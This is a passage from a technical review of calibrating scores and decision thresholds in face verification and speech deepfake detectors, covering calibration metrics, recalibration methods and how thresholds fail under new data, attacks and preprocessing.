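ECE depends on how samples are binned and on the size of the test set. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 samples, the share of correct decisions will differ from 0.9 by about 0.024 on average by chance alone, and ECE counts this as miscalibration. With 10,000 samples, the average difference is 0.0024. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found in simulations that this bias is larger for better-calibrated models, so measured improvements become unreliable when the remaining calibration errors are small. Wide bins can make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident samples in the same bin cancel out.

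Some measures also depend on the mix of classes in the test set. The main ASVspoof 5 evaluation set has 138,688 bona fide recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones, so about 80% are spoofed, while the organisers assume 5% in their detection cost. An ECE computed directly on these recordings would describe a service where four in five samples are spoofs. The detection cost and Cllr avoid this problem because errors are calculated separately for each class. The Brier score can also be rewritten so that the tester chooses the class shares.

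Calibration errors can cancel out across groups of customers, as they can across classes. A system that assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every decision has an ECE of zero if it is right 90% of the time for half of its customers and 100% of the time for the rest. Cllr and the Brier score don't show this difference either unless the tester calculates them for each group.

Calibration is hardest to measure at the extremes, where verification thresholds usually lie. NIST's limit is one false match in 10,000 impostor comparisons, and a small test will almost never include an event that rare. If a system makes 1,000 decisions with a stated confidence of 0.9999 and all are correct, its true error rate could still be 0.3%, 30 times the stated rate. A system with that error rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000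 decisions without an error. Cllr also changes little when errors are this rare. If one spoof in 10,000 gets an LLR of +10, Cllr rises by only 0.0007.

### Newer measures

Several recent papers measure calibration error without bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) starts from the known result that no method can estimate the true calibration error with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. When every stated probability is different, each occurs with only one outcome, so the data can't rule out true frequencies that jump up and down between neighbouring values. The paper's measure, rankECE, compares samples whose stated probabilities are adjacent when sorted. In the paper's theory and experiments, it approximates the true error better than bins do.

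Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use a recalibration function instead. They fit it on part of the test data and apply it to the rest, but only to decide whether each stated probability is too high or too low. They subtract the outcome from the probability if it is judged too high, do the reverse if it is judged too low, and average the results to estimate the calibration error. Errors in direction lower the estimate, so on average it never exceeds the true error. The method also gives separate estimates of overconfidence and underconfidence. On two-class tasks with a known calibration error, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators.

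These measures deal with bins but still average gaps over all samples. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that a gap of 0.05 matters more at high confidence. If a system states 0.55 and is right half the time, it makes 50% errors instead of the promised 45%. If it states 0.95 and is right 90% of the time, it makes twice as many errors as promised. Their calibrated size ratio accounts for this by weighting each wrong decision by the inverse of its stated chance of error:

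$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{conf}_i}$$

A calibrated system has a ratio close to 1. A ratio of 10 means that one would expect a calibrated system to make the observed errors only in a test set ten times as large. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily high while the ECE stays below $1/N$.

The table applies these measures to the detector that correctly accepted 990 customers with scores of 0.999 and wrongly accepted 10 spoofs with scores of either 0.99 or 0.999. The row without bins shows the error that V-ECE is meant to estimate.

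| Measure | Spoofs at 0.99 | Spoofs at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Calibration error without bins | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Brier score relative to ignoring the samples | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Calibrated size ratio | 1.0 | 10 |
| Cllr | 3.32 | 4.98 |
| Minimum Cllr | 0 | 1 |

The calibrated size ratio is about nine standard deviations above what chance would produce in a calibrated system when the spoofs score 0.999, but it does not detect the miscalibration when they score 0.99. In the second case, the detector should have made about 0.1 errors at 0.99 but made 10, and it should have made about one error at 0.999 but made none. These two deviations offset each other exactly in the ratio. The minimum Cllr also differs between the two cases. A threshold of 0.995 would reject every spoof at 0.99, because they all score below the customers, but no threshold can separate spoofs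 at 0.999 from customers with the same score.

Calibration metrics can't account for samples missing from the test set. Brümmer and colleagues stress that no calibration method is guaranteed to work on unseen data, and Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that a good ratio may mean little if the inputs change after deployment. The 542,086 spoofed recordings in ASVspoof 5 come from only 16 attacks. If a seventeenth were added, all attacks were equally common, and the detector T27 gave every recording from the new attack an LLR of +10, its Cllr would rise from 0.19 to about 0.61, even though its scores for the original recordings would stay the same.

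## Converting scores into probabilities after training

Developers can correct a model's stated probabilities without retraining it. They run the model on labelled samples that were not used in training, fit a simple function that turns its scores into probabilities or LLRs, and apply this function to every later score. Guo and colleagues note that the labelled samples can be the same held-out set used to choose training settings. The methods assume that these samples come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use.

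### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$. For a two-class attack detector with logit $z$, the calibrated probability is $\sigma(z/T)$. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out samples. A temperature of 2 turns a logit of 4.6 into 2.3, which lowers the bona fide score from 0.99 to 0.91. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which would suit the underconfident image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues found.

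Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it needs little data. It worked surprisingly well on most of the image and document datasets that Guo and colleagues tested.

Temperature scaling can't shift the scores. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. If half of the samples with a logit of 6 are spoofs, those samples should get 0.5, but no finite temperature will produce that probability. A change in the share of spoofs causes the same problem because it adds a constant to the log-odds.

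### Logistic regression with a slope and an offset

Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ to convert a score $z$ into the calibrated probability $\sigma(az+b)$. Temperature scaling is the special case where $a=1/T$ and $b=0$, so it cannot shift the scores. Platt scaling needs labelled samples from both classes, though not necessarily many. Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, found that about 1,000 files were sometimes enough to be useful.

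The resulting probability includes the mix of classes in the calibration data. If four in five calibration samples are spoofs, the fitted offset is about 1.4 lower than it would be with equal numbers. Speaker recognition avoids this by fitting an LLR, $\ell=as+b$, with a loss that contains the prior explicitly. Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Different Calibration Methods for Deep Speaker Embedding based Verification Systems*, give it as

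$$C_\pi=\frac{\pi}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{G}}\log\left(1+e^{-(\ell_i+\lambda)}\right)+\frac{1-\pi}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\log\left(1+e^{\ell_i+\lambda}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ contains the genuine comparisons, $\mathcal{I}$ the impostor comparisons, and $\lambda=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. The loss averages each class separately, so it doesn't matter how many comparisons of each kind the developers collected. Because $\lambda$ already accounts for the prior, $a$ and $b$ only have to describe the evidence. The choice of $\pi$ determines which decision threshold the fit favours. At $\pi=0.5$, the loss is Cllr multiplied by $\log 2$. Lavrentyeva and colleagues saw no big difference between systems trained with Cllr and with other priors.

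A slope and an offset were fitted to cosine scores from a 2018 speaker evaluation and tested on the 2019 evaluation, which had similar recordings. The actual detection cost was 0.185, compared with a minimum of 0.162, so miscalibration added about 14%. The gap was much wider on recordings made under other conditions. For faces, *Score Calibration in Face Recognition* (2014) found that a linear map also made scores less misleading as likelihood ratios.

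A straight line is exactly right if the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection* uses this case to calculate the slope and offset directly. With means $\mu_b$ for bona fide samples and $\mu_s$ for spoofs, and a shared standard deviation $\sigma_0$, they are

$$a=\frac{\mu_b-\mu_s}{\sigma_0^2},\qquad b=-\frac{a(\mu_b+\mu_s)}{2}$$

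If the spreads differ, the true LLR is a curve. Suppose a comparator's impostor scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its genuine scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The true LLR then falls as the similarity falls, but only down to a similarity of about −0.03. Below that, the LLR rises as the similarity falls further, because the wider genuine distribution has the heavier tail. A straight line misses this bend, which may be an advantage, since few banks would want to treat a similarity of −0.5 as evidence of a match.

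The fit can also fail when every bona fide sample in the calibration set scores above every spoof. A steeper slope then always lowers the loss, just as larger logits do in training. The slope grows until the software stops or a penalty on large values limits it, and the resulting LLRs have little to do with the real error rate.

### One raw score, two decisions

Suppose an attack detector's logits average 10 for bona fide samples and 2 for spoofs, with a standard deviation of 4 in both classes. The formula gives a slope of $8/16=0.5$ and an offset of −3. For a new sample with a logit of 9, the detector's sigmoid gives a bona fide score of 0.9999, but the calibrated LLR is $0.5\times9-3=1.5$, which means that such a logit is only about 4.5 times as common among bona fide samples as among spoofs.

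If accepting a spoof is ten times as costly as rejecting a customer, the bank should accept when

$$\mathrm{LLR}\ge\log 10+\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are bona fide.

| Share of attempts that are bona fide | LLR threshold | Same threshold as a raw logit | Probability that this sample is bona fide | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −2.29 | 1.4 | 0.998 | accept |
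| 50% | 2.30 | 10.6 | 0.82 | reject |

The sample in the second row is still more likely to be bona fide (82%) than a spoof (18%). The bank rejects it because accepting a spoof costs ten times as much as turning away a customer, so accepting the sample has the higher expected cost.

The two rows use the same calibration and differ only in the threshold. Forensic science also separates calibration from the choice of threshold. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* explains that the examiner reports an LLR and the court sets the threshold.

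### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. Developers run the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on held-out samples and use the resulting step function to convert new scores into probabilities. Testers use the same algorithm to find the minimum Cllr. The data determine the number of steps and their heights. Guo and colleagues describe isotonic regression as a generalisation of histogram binning, in which developers first divide the scores into bins and then assign each bin a probability equal to the share of its samples that belong to the positive class.

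This flexibility lets the method follow a curve that a straight line would miss, but it also makes the method sensitive to chance. In the earlier example with six samples, the function has only three levels: 0, 0.5 and 1. A new sample with a score of 7 would get a probability of 1, and if that sample were a spoof, Cllr would be infinite.

As the calibration set grows, the fitted function becomes reliable in the middle before it does at the ends. A set of 3,000 impostor comparisons may contain none that score above a threshold meant to let through one in 10,000. Isotonic regression would then assign a match probability of 1 to every score above that threshold. Developers can cap the probabilities, but they have to choose the cap by judgement because the data contain no errors above the threshold from which to estimate it.

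### Angular scaling for face similarities

Xu and colleagues developed angular scaling for the distance-based confidence described earlier, which rises in a straight line from 0.5 at the threshold to 1 at either end of the cosine scale. Multiplying the similarities by a constant would have no effect on this measure. The threshold and the ends of the scale would grow by the same factor, which cancels out:

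$$\frac{ks-kt}{k-kt}=\frac{s-t}{1-t}$$

They therefore rescale the angle between the two embeddings instead:

$$\psi(s)=\cos\bigl(w\arccos(s)+b\bigr)$$

The method fits two parameters, a positive factor $w$ and an offset $b$, to labelled pairs by minimising the average of $(\psi(s_i)-Z_i)^2$, where $Z_i$ is 1 for a genuine pair and −1 for an impostor pair. It then applies $\psi$ to both the score and the threshold and calculates the confidence from the new values.

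The squared loss explains why this can produce calibrated confidence. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs with a given similarity are genuine, the loss for that similarity is lowest at $\psi=2p-1$. When the new threshold is 0, the confidence in an acceptance is $(1+\psi)/2$, which equals $p$. In the experiments on family photos, the thresholds moved close to 0. But the confidence at the threshold is 0.5 by definition, which is miscalibrated if a bank needs a threshold where $p$ is far from 0.5 to keep false matches rare.

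The table shows the expected calibration error for some of the networks tested, with isotonic regression and histogram binning for comparison. ResNet101 is a much deeper network than VGG16.

| Photos and network | Uncalibrated | Angular scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (faces), ResNet101 | 0.2848 | 0.0078 | 0.0016 | 0.0122 |
| LFW (faces), VGG16 | 0.2467 | 0.0154 | 0.0158 | 0.0256 |
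| IJB-C (faces), ResNet101 | 0.2964 | 0.0047 | 0.0097 | 0.0118 |
| FIW (kinship), ResNet101 | 0.2285 | 0.0208 | 0.0251 | 0.0247 |
| FIW (kinship), VGG16 | 0.0787 | 0.0154 | 0.0470 | 0.0151 |

Angular scaling had the lowest error in 17 of the 30 comparisons that Xu and colleagues report, but all three methods usually removed most of the error. Much of that error came from the straight-line formula, which made the networks look underconfident. On LFW, calibration raised ResNet101's average confidence from 70.7% to 98.8%, close to its accuracy. These results are therefore weak evidence that angular scaling can correct overconfidence.

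Xu and colleagues left out Platt scaling because they considered it not directly applicable to face verification. The cancellation described above does rule out simple scaling for their confidence measure, but a bank can skip that measure and convert the cosine directly into an LLR with a slope and an offset, as Lavrentyeva and colleagues did for voices. A comparison with that method would have been more informative.

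Angular scaling can also reverse the order of the scores. The argument that it preserves order requires the new angle to stay between 0 and $\pi$, but the published algorithm doesn't enforce this. Suppose $w=3$ and $b=-2.23$, which moves a threshold of 0.3 to 0. A similarity of 0.65 gets a confidence of 0.97, up from 0.75. The confidence reaches 1 at a similarity of about 0.74, where the new angle is 0. Above that similarity, the angle is negative and the cosine falls again, so a similarity of 0.9 gets a confidence of only 0.82. Clipping the angle at 0 and $\pi$ would prevent the reversal, but it would give all similarities above about 0.74 the same confidence.

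### Why an increasing map cannot fix the ranking

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function, such as a line with a positive slope. For any two scores, $s_i>s_j$ exactly when $g(s_i)>g(s_j)$, so the ranking stays the same. For any threshold $t$,

$$s\ge t\iff g(s)\ge g(t)$$

so the new scores with threshold $g(t)$ lead to the same decisions as the old scores with threshold $t$. Both error rates are therefore the same too. The ROC curve plots the two error rates against each other over all thresholds, so it does not change, and neither does the EER, which is a point on that curve. The same holds for the minimum detection cost and the minimum Cllr.

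Suppose a spoof has a logit of 9 and a genuine customer in poor light has a logit of 7. The map from the worked example gives them LLRs of 1.5 and 0.5. Any threshold that accepts the customer still accepts the spoof. Calibration can lower the confidence in both and move the threshold, but it can't give the spoof a lower score than the customer.

Moving the threshold can still make a large difference. On the In-The-Wild speech collection, Lopez and colleagues' best model had an EER of 3.19%, so it would have been right 96.8% of the time at the EER threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it was right only 90.3% of the time. A suitable increasing map could have recovered most of the difference, but it would have to be found from the calibration data. The calibration Lopez and colleagues tried did not improve this model's results, so they reported its uncalibrated scores.

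The proof does not cover some methods. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can tie them, which may change the EER slightly. Maps that also use information such as recording quality can change the order. Temperature scaling can too, if a detector has more than two classes. Suppose a detector has four classes. Sample A's "living face" logit is 0.5 higher than its "print" logit and 20 higher than the other two, while sample B's is 1.8 higher than all three of the others. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of a living face are 0.62 for A and 0.67 for B. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.56 and 0.45. Each sample's most probable class stays the same, but A now ranks above B by bona fide score.

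### How much calibration repaired on ASVspoof 5

The *WeDefense* experiment described earlier calibrated scores with a slope and an offset fitted by logistic regression. On the new attacks in the evaluation set, this cut Cllr from 5.919 to 0.914 for ResNet18 and from 1.279 to 0.564 for the better detector, which is built on a pretrained speech model.

In principle, the raw LLRs should already be calibrated. The developers suggest that, in practice, overfitting or a mismatch between training and test data can often destroy this calibration.

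The calibrated ResNet18 was only 8.6% better than a detector that ignores the recordings, which scores 1. Its scores were no longer badly misleading, but they carried very little information.

The Cllr values alone can't show how much of the remaining 0.914 is calibration loss, because *WeDefense* does not report the minimum Cllr.

The bell-curve estimate used earlier for the better detector puts ResNet18's minimum Cllr at roughly 0.87, based on its EER of 32.6% on the evaluation set. Nearly all of the 0.914 Cllr would therefore come from poor discrimination.

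This estimate is imprecise. On the development set, ResNet18's EER of 18.6% implies a minimum Cllr of about 0.58, but its actual Cllr was 0.538, and the actual value cannot be below the true minimum. The estimate was therefore at least 0.04 too high, which is about as large as the calibration loss it implies on the evaluation set. Even so, the better detector's calibrated Cllr rose from 0.076 on the development set to 0.564 on the evaluation set partly because the detector discriminated less well. Its EER rose from 1.2% to 8.1%, which no increasing map of its scores could have prevented.

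### The choice of calibration data

The detector made of five small experts, each looking for one artefact of synthetic speech, gives a clearer view of how calibration data matter. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* compared four sources of fake recordings for calibrating the experts, and then added up their LLRs:

- real speech altered to contain each expert's artefact, as in training
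- attacks from ASVspoof 2015, chosen separately to match each expert
- attacks from ASVspoof 2019, again chosen to match each expert
- the same ASVspoof 2019 attacks, pooled into one set for all five experts

On ASVspoof 2019 test recordings, only the pooled set gave a Cllr below 1. Its best Cllr was 0.638, with an EER of 19.76%. The bell-curve estimate of the minimum Cllr at that EER is about 0.61, so little of the remaining loss seems to come from miscalibration.

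The last two choices used the same attacks and differed only in whether each expert was also calibrated on fakes chosen for the others. Their results probably differed because an expert calibrated only on matching fakes learns to treat a missing artefact as strong evidence of real speech.

Suppose there are five attacks, each with its own artefact. Each artefact appears in 90% of the recordings from its own attack and in 10% of all other recordings, whether real or fake. The table shows the LLRs for a fake that contains one artefact, with positive values favouring "fake".

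| Calibration data | Expert that finds its artefact | Each of the other four | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching attack only | 2.2 | −2.2 | −6.6 |
| All five attacks pooled | 0.96 | −0.20 | 0.17 |

If each expert's scores are calibrated only on attacks that leave the artefact it detects, the sum of the experts' scores can be strong evidence that a fake is real. Calibrating each expert on all the attacks pooled together reduces this problem. Most fakes in the pool lack any given expert's artefact, so its absence counts for little.

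The number of recordings mattered much less than their source. The researchers tried between 10 and 1,000 fakes per attack and got their best result with 50. Changing the calibration function also had little effect with the pooled set. The bell-curve formula did slightly better than a flexible estimate of each class's score distribution, which doesn't guarantee that the calibrated output rises with the score.

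The test favoured the pooled set in one respect, because the test data included new recordings of the three attacks used for calibration, along with seven other kinds of synthetic speech. The Cllr of 0.638 therefore covers both familiar and unfamiliar attacks, and the result on the unfamiliar ones alone may be worse.

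## What happens when a calibrated threshold meets new conditions

A bank that calibrated its models on last year's customers will soon use those models with new phones, in new countries and against new attacks. The scores change, but the calibration function and the threshold stay the same. Whether moving the threshold can correct the resulting errors depends on what has changed.

### Shifted scores, greater overlap and a new prior

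The earlier comparator's genuine scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 and its impostor scores follow one centred on 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the errors it makes at a fixed threshold of 0.3 after different changes.

| Change | Genuine attempts rejected | Impostors accepted | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Every score falls by 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
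| Every score halves | 84.1% | almost none | 2.3% |
| The two averages move to 0.4 and 0.2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Impostors rise from half of all attempts to 90% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Shifting or stretching the scores leaves the equal error rate (EER) unchanged, as does any increasing map. Moving the threshold to 0.2 after the scores fall, or to 0.15 after they are halved, brings both error rates back to 2.3%.

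When the average scores of the two classes move closer together, the classes overlap more and errors increase, even though the old threshold is still the best one. The old calibration function also becomes overconfident. At a similarity of 0.45 it still gives a match probability of 0.998, but the correct value is now 0.953, so acceptances at that score are wrong about 19 times as often as it predicts.

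A new prior changes neither error rate, but it changes the share of acceptances that are wrong. When impostors make up 90% of attempts, that share rises from 2.3% to 17%. The LLRs are still correct, so a bank that knows the new prior can calculate the new threshold, about 0.355 if it wants the fewest errors.

### A speech detector away from home

In practice, several of these changes can happen at once. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured the combined effect on a synthetic speech detector. They used SSL-AASIST, which adds the AASIST detector to a large pretrained speech model. Its developers had trained the version they used on ASVspoof 2019. Its score is the bona fide logit minus the spoof logit. On about 31,700 ASVspoof 2019 test recordings, a threshold of 4.97 made the two error rates equal, giving an EER of 0.21%.

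Zhou and Wang then ran the unchanged detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of 19,963 bona fide speech recordings and 11,816 spoofs that Lopez and colleagues also used. The EER was 11.2%, which suggests a weaker but usable detector. But at the old threshold, the detector rejected 78.7% of the bona fide speech and accepted 0.3% of the spoofs, so the half total error rate, the average of the two, was 39.5%.

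Relying on the old threshold in new conditions would harm honest users. On the ASVspoof recordings, only about one in 4,000 rejected recordings was genuine, so a bank could have treated a rejection as near-proof of fraud. On In-the-Wild, the error rates imply that 57% of the rejected recordings were genuine. The old threshold corresponds to a softmax probability of 0.993, so the detector would reject a recording even if it assigned a 99% probability that the speech was genuine.

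A threshold chosen with the In-the-Wild labels would bring both error rates to 11.2%. The threshold's position therefore accounts for about 28 of the 39.5 percentage points, and greater overlap between the classes accounts for the rest.

In one case in *QBFF*, almost the whole loss came from the scale or position of the scores. The detector, trained on ASVspoof 5, had a minimum detection cost of 0.233 on that collection and 0.229 on In-the-Wild, so it separated the classes about equally well on both. But its actual cost at the threshold fixed in advance rose from 0.278 to 0.659. Its Cllr rose from 0.56 to 2.10, which is worse than ignoring the recordings. These are averages over three training runs.

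### Seven corrections without labels

A bank operating in new conditions quickly collects many recordings but doesn't know which are spoofs. Zhou and Wang tested seven corrections that need no labels from the new setting. For most of these corrections, they applied the same one to both the ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild recordings, recalculated the EER threshold on ASVspoof 2019, and used that threshold on In-the-Wild. The quartile method sets its own threshold.

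| Correction | EER | Average error | Bona fide rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 39.5% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Standardise the scores | 11.2% | 45.0% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| Fit a temperature and shift to the top and bottom quarters | 11.2% | 24.4% | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Align the average embedding | 11.2% | 46.7% | 93.2% | 0.1% |
| Align the average and covariance of the embeddings (CORAL) | 11.1% | 43.7% | 87.2% | 0.2% |
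| Normalise against similar new recordings | 60.2% | 60.7% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Normalise against similar bona fide recordings from ASVspoof 2019 | 12.1% | 38.6% | 76.1% | 1.2% |
| Re-estimate the batch normalisation averages | 11.2% | 39.3% | 78.3% | 0.3% |

The first three corrections apply an increasing function to the scores, so they can only move the operating point. Two of them moved it in the wrong direction.

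Standardising the scores means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, but the average depends on the proportion of bona fide recordings. Suppose every spoof scores −5 and every bona fide recording scores 5. The average would be about −4 on ASVspoof, where about 10% of recordings were bona fide, and 1.3 on In-the-Wild, where 63% were. Making the averages equal would mean subtracting 5.3 from every In-the-Wild score, which would lower bona fide speech from 5 to −0.3, below a threshold of 0. Aligning the average embedding has the same effect because, with a fixed final layer, it adds a constant to every score.

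CORAL also matches how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. It can change the ranking, but it improved the EER by less than 0.1 percentage points and caused more genuine speech to be rejected. Re-estimating the averages inside the batch normalisation layers had almost no effect, so Zhou and Wang conclude that those averages are not the problem.

The worst result came from a method borrowed from speaker recognition. For each recording, it finds the 100 most similar recordings in the new collection, subtracts their average score from the recording's own score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. In speaker recognition, the comparison group contains only impostors. Here, it contained both spoofs and genuine speech, and the recordings most similar to a spoof were mostly other spoofs. Subtracting their average therefore removed the difference the detector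 relies on. Groups of 300 or 1,000 recordings did no better.

Using only bona fide recordings from ASVspoof 2019 as the comparison group avoided this collapse but achieved little. The group's average and standard deviation hardly changed from one test recording to the next, so the method applied nearly the same shift to every score.

### Why the best correction failed on the next collection

The quartile method labels the highest-scoring quarter of the new recordings as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as spoofs. It then fits a temperature and a shift to these guessed labels and puts the threshold at zero on the corrected scale. On In-the-Wild, both classes are large enough for the guesses to be mostly right, and the true boundary lies between the two groups, so the average error fell from 39.5% to 24.4%. The detector still rejected almost half of the genuine speech.

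Zhou and Wang repeated the test on 30,592 recordings from the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, of which 96% are spoofs. Without a correction, the old threshold rejected 33.9% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.2% of the spoofs, for an average error of 17.1%. With the quartile method, the detector accepted every recording, so the average error was 50%.

The highest-scoring quarter of this collection contains 7,648 recordings, but the whole collection has only 1,149 bona fide recordings. At least 85% of the recordings the method labelled bona fide were therefore spoofs, and it was in effect separating high-scoring spoofs from low-scoring ones.

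The fit was also numerically unstable. The method defines the two groups by their scores, so they never overlap, and the fit has no best solution, as with any perfectly separated calibration set. The boundary can end up anywhere between the groups, depending on when the software stops. Zhou and Wang limited the fit to 100 iterations. When they let it converge, the average error was 17.4% on the 2021 recordings and 25.2% on In-the-Wild. The complete collapse was therefore partly due to stopping early, but the finished fit was still no better than the uncorrected threshold. Any boundary between the two groups accepts the whole top quarter, which here includes at least 22% of the spoofs.

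A bank would have the opposite problem, because spoofs are rare among its login attempts. If one attempt in a thousand is a spoof, the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts comes almost entirely from customers, and a boundary just above that group rejects about a quarter of genuine attempts.

CORAL was the only correction that helped on the 2021 recordings, lowering the average error to 15.5%, but it had worsened results on In-the-Wild. Zhou and Wang recommend testing any such correction on at least two mixes of classes. They suggest that a method that accounts for the prior might be more robust, but they did not test one. They also examined only one detector, so the size of these effects may differ for others.

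### Thresholds set on synthetic faces

An old threshold can also be too lenient. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, found errors in both directions while studying how to set thresholds for European border checks. The European Union's Entry/Exit System registers travellers from outside the EU, and each country compares the traveller's face with the passport photo. EU rules set error limits for the central matching service but do not specify how a country should choose the threshold for its own check. Privacy law makes it hard to collect real face images to calibrate one, so Apila tested whether computer-generated faces could replace them.

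The study used EdgeFace-S, a small face network, and two collections of synthetic face images. FLUXSyn-ID has 14,889 invented people, each with a document-style portrait and live-style pictures. Syn-Multi-PIE has 10,000 invented people, with controlled changes in pose and lighting. For each collection, Apila scored 100 million impostor pairs and set the threshold so that the desired share of them scored above it. For an FMR of 0.1%, the threshold was 0.492 on FLUXSyn-ID and 0.640 on Syn-Multi-PIE.

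Apila then tested the thresholds on other collections, including two of real faces. Color FERET contains frontal portraits taken under controlled conditions, while the CFPW pictures vary much more in expression and lighting.

| Source of threshold | Test faces | FMR, 0.1% target | FNMR, 0.1% target | FMR, 0.01% target | FNMR, 0.01% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | Syn-Multi-PIE | 2.39% | 0.07% | 0.57% | 0.79% |
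| Syn-Multi-PIE | FLUXSyn-ID | 0.0006% | 0.21% | under 0.0002% | 3.07% |
| FLUXSyn-ID | Color FERET | 0.0007% | 0.00% | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | Color FERET | 0.0002% | 0.33% | under 0.0002% | 1.97% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | CFPW | under 0.0002% | 28.5% | under 0.0002% | 48.8% |
| Both synthetic sets | CFPW | under 0.0002% | 14.2% | under 0.0002% | 32.8% |

The FLUXSyn-ID threshold accepted 24 times as many impostors as intended on the other synthetic collection, and 57 times as many at the stricter setting. On real faces, the observed false match rate (FMR) was far below the target. The Color FERET figures are rough because 0.0007% of its 3.7 million impostor pairs is only about 26 pairs, but an FMR of 0.1% would have meant about 3,700.

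A likely cause is that the network gives pairs of different synthetic people higher similarity scores than pairs of different real people. The average similarity between two different people was 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE and 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID, but only 0.015 in both real collections. A threshold strict enough for the synthetic people is therefore stricter than necessary for real people.

On Color FERET, this extra strictness added few false rejections because genuine pairs had an average similarity of 0.876. On CFPW the average was 0.692, much closer to the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold of 0.640, and the system rejected 28.5% of genuine pairs. The threshold from the combined synthetic sets, 0.567, halved these rejections and still kept the FMR below 0.0002%.

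The choice of threshold also affects how many morphs pass. Apila compared 2,175 morphs with pictures of both contributors. The share of morphs that the system accepted as the less similar contributor matters most, because such a morph passes as both people.

| Source of threshold | More similar contributor, 0.1% target | Less similar contributor, 0.1% target | More similar contributor, 0.01% target | Less similar contributor, 0.01% target |
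|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 99.7% | 73.4% | 96.9% | 40.8% |
| Both synthetic sets | 97.2% | 41.6% | 77.1% | 8.8% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 83.4% | 13.6% | 50.3% | 1.8% |

The FLUXSyn-ID threshold rejected the fewest genuine pairs but was the most vulnerable to morphs. At a nominal FMR of 0.1%, it accepted 73.4% of the morphs as both contributors. The Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, at the same nominal FMR, accepted 13.6% but rejected many more genuine pairs.

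Apila recommends using synthetic faces for development and to set a first threshold, then testing on real faces from the intended setting. The study used one small network. Apila expects border pictures to fall between the controlled portraits of Color FERET and the varied pictures of CFPW.

### The same photos, cropped differently

A change in software can make a threshold wrong even if the network and the photos stay the same. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined research on altering photos so that face recognition fails. Since 2021, papers in this field have copied the same four thresholds, one per network, and assumed that each gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1%.

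Working face recognition systems usually find the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and scale the face to a standard position, and crop out the rest. On 500 photos prepared this way, the copied thresholds gave false match rates (FMRs) between 0.79% and 2.04%. In many of the papers, the whole photo is instead shrunk to the network's input size. Preparing the same 500 photos that way gave FMRs between 2.32% and 5.36%.

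Parlayıcı and colleagues explain that whole photos of different people share backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity. One network, MobileFace, needed a threshold of 0.288 on cropped faces and 0.402 on whole photos for an FMR of 1%. The 500 photos were not labelled with names, so the researchers repeated the test on a labelled set with one photo per person. In that test, the FMRs were 0.5–2.0% on cropped faces and 1.5–8.9% on whole photos. A bank app update that changed the cropping could therefore multiply false matches even if the comparator stayed the same.

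### Calibration functions on new attacks and new recordings

A calibration function, which converts scores into probabilities, has the same weakness as a threshold because it ties each probability to a particular score. *QBFF* fitted calibration functions on the ASVspoof 5 development set. On the evaluation set, the best of them cut the ECE of the detector discussed above from 0.198 to 0.025. The paper also applied isotonic maps from the development set to In-the-Wild, but reports the result only as reliability diagrams, without an ECE. Its evidence of a large improvement is therefore limited to ASVspoof 5.

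*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) isolates the effect of new attacks. It uses 4,080 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 development set, with spoofs from eight synthesis methods. The researchers fitted a calibration function using seven of the methods, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for each method.

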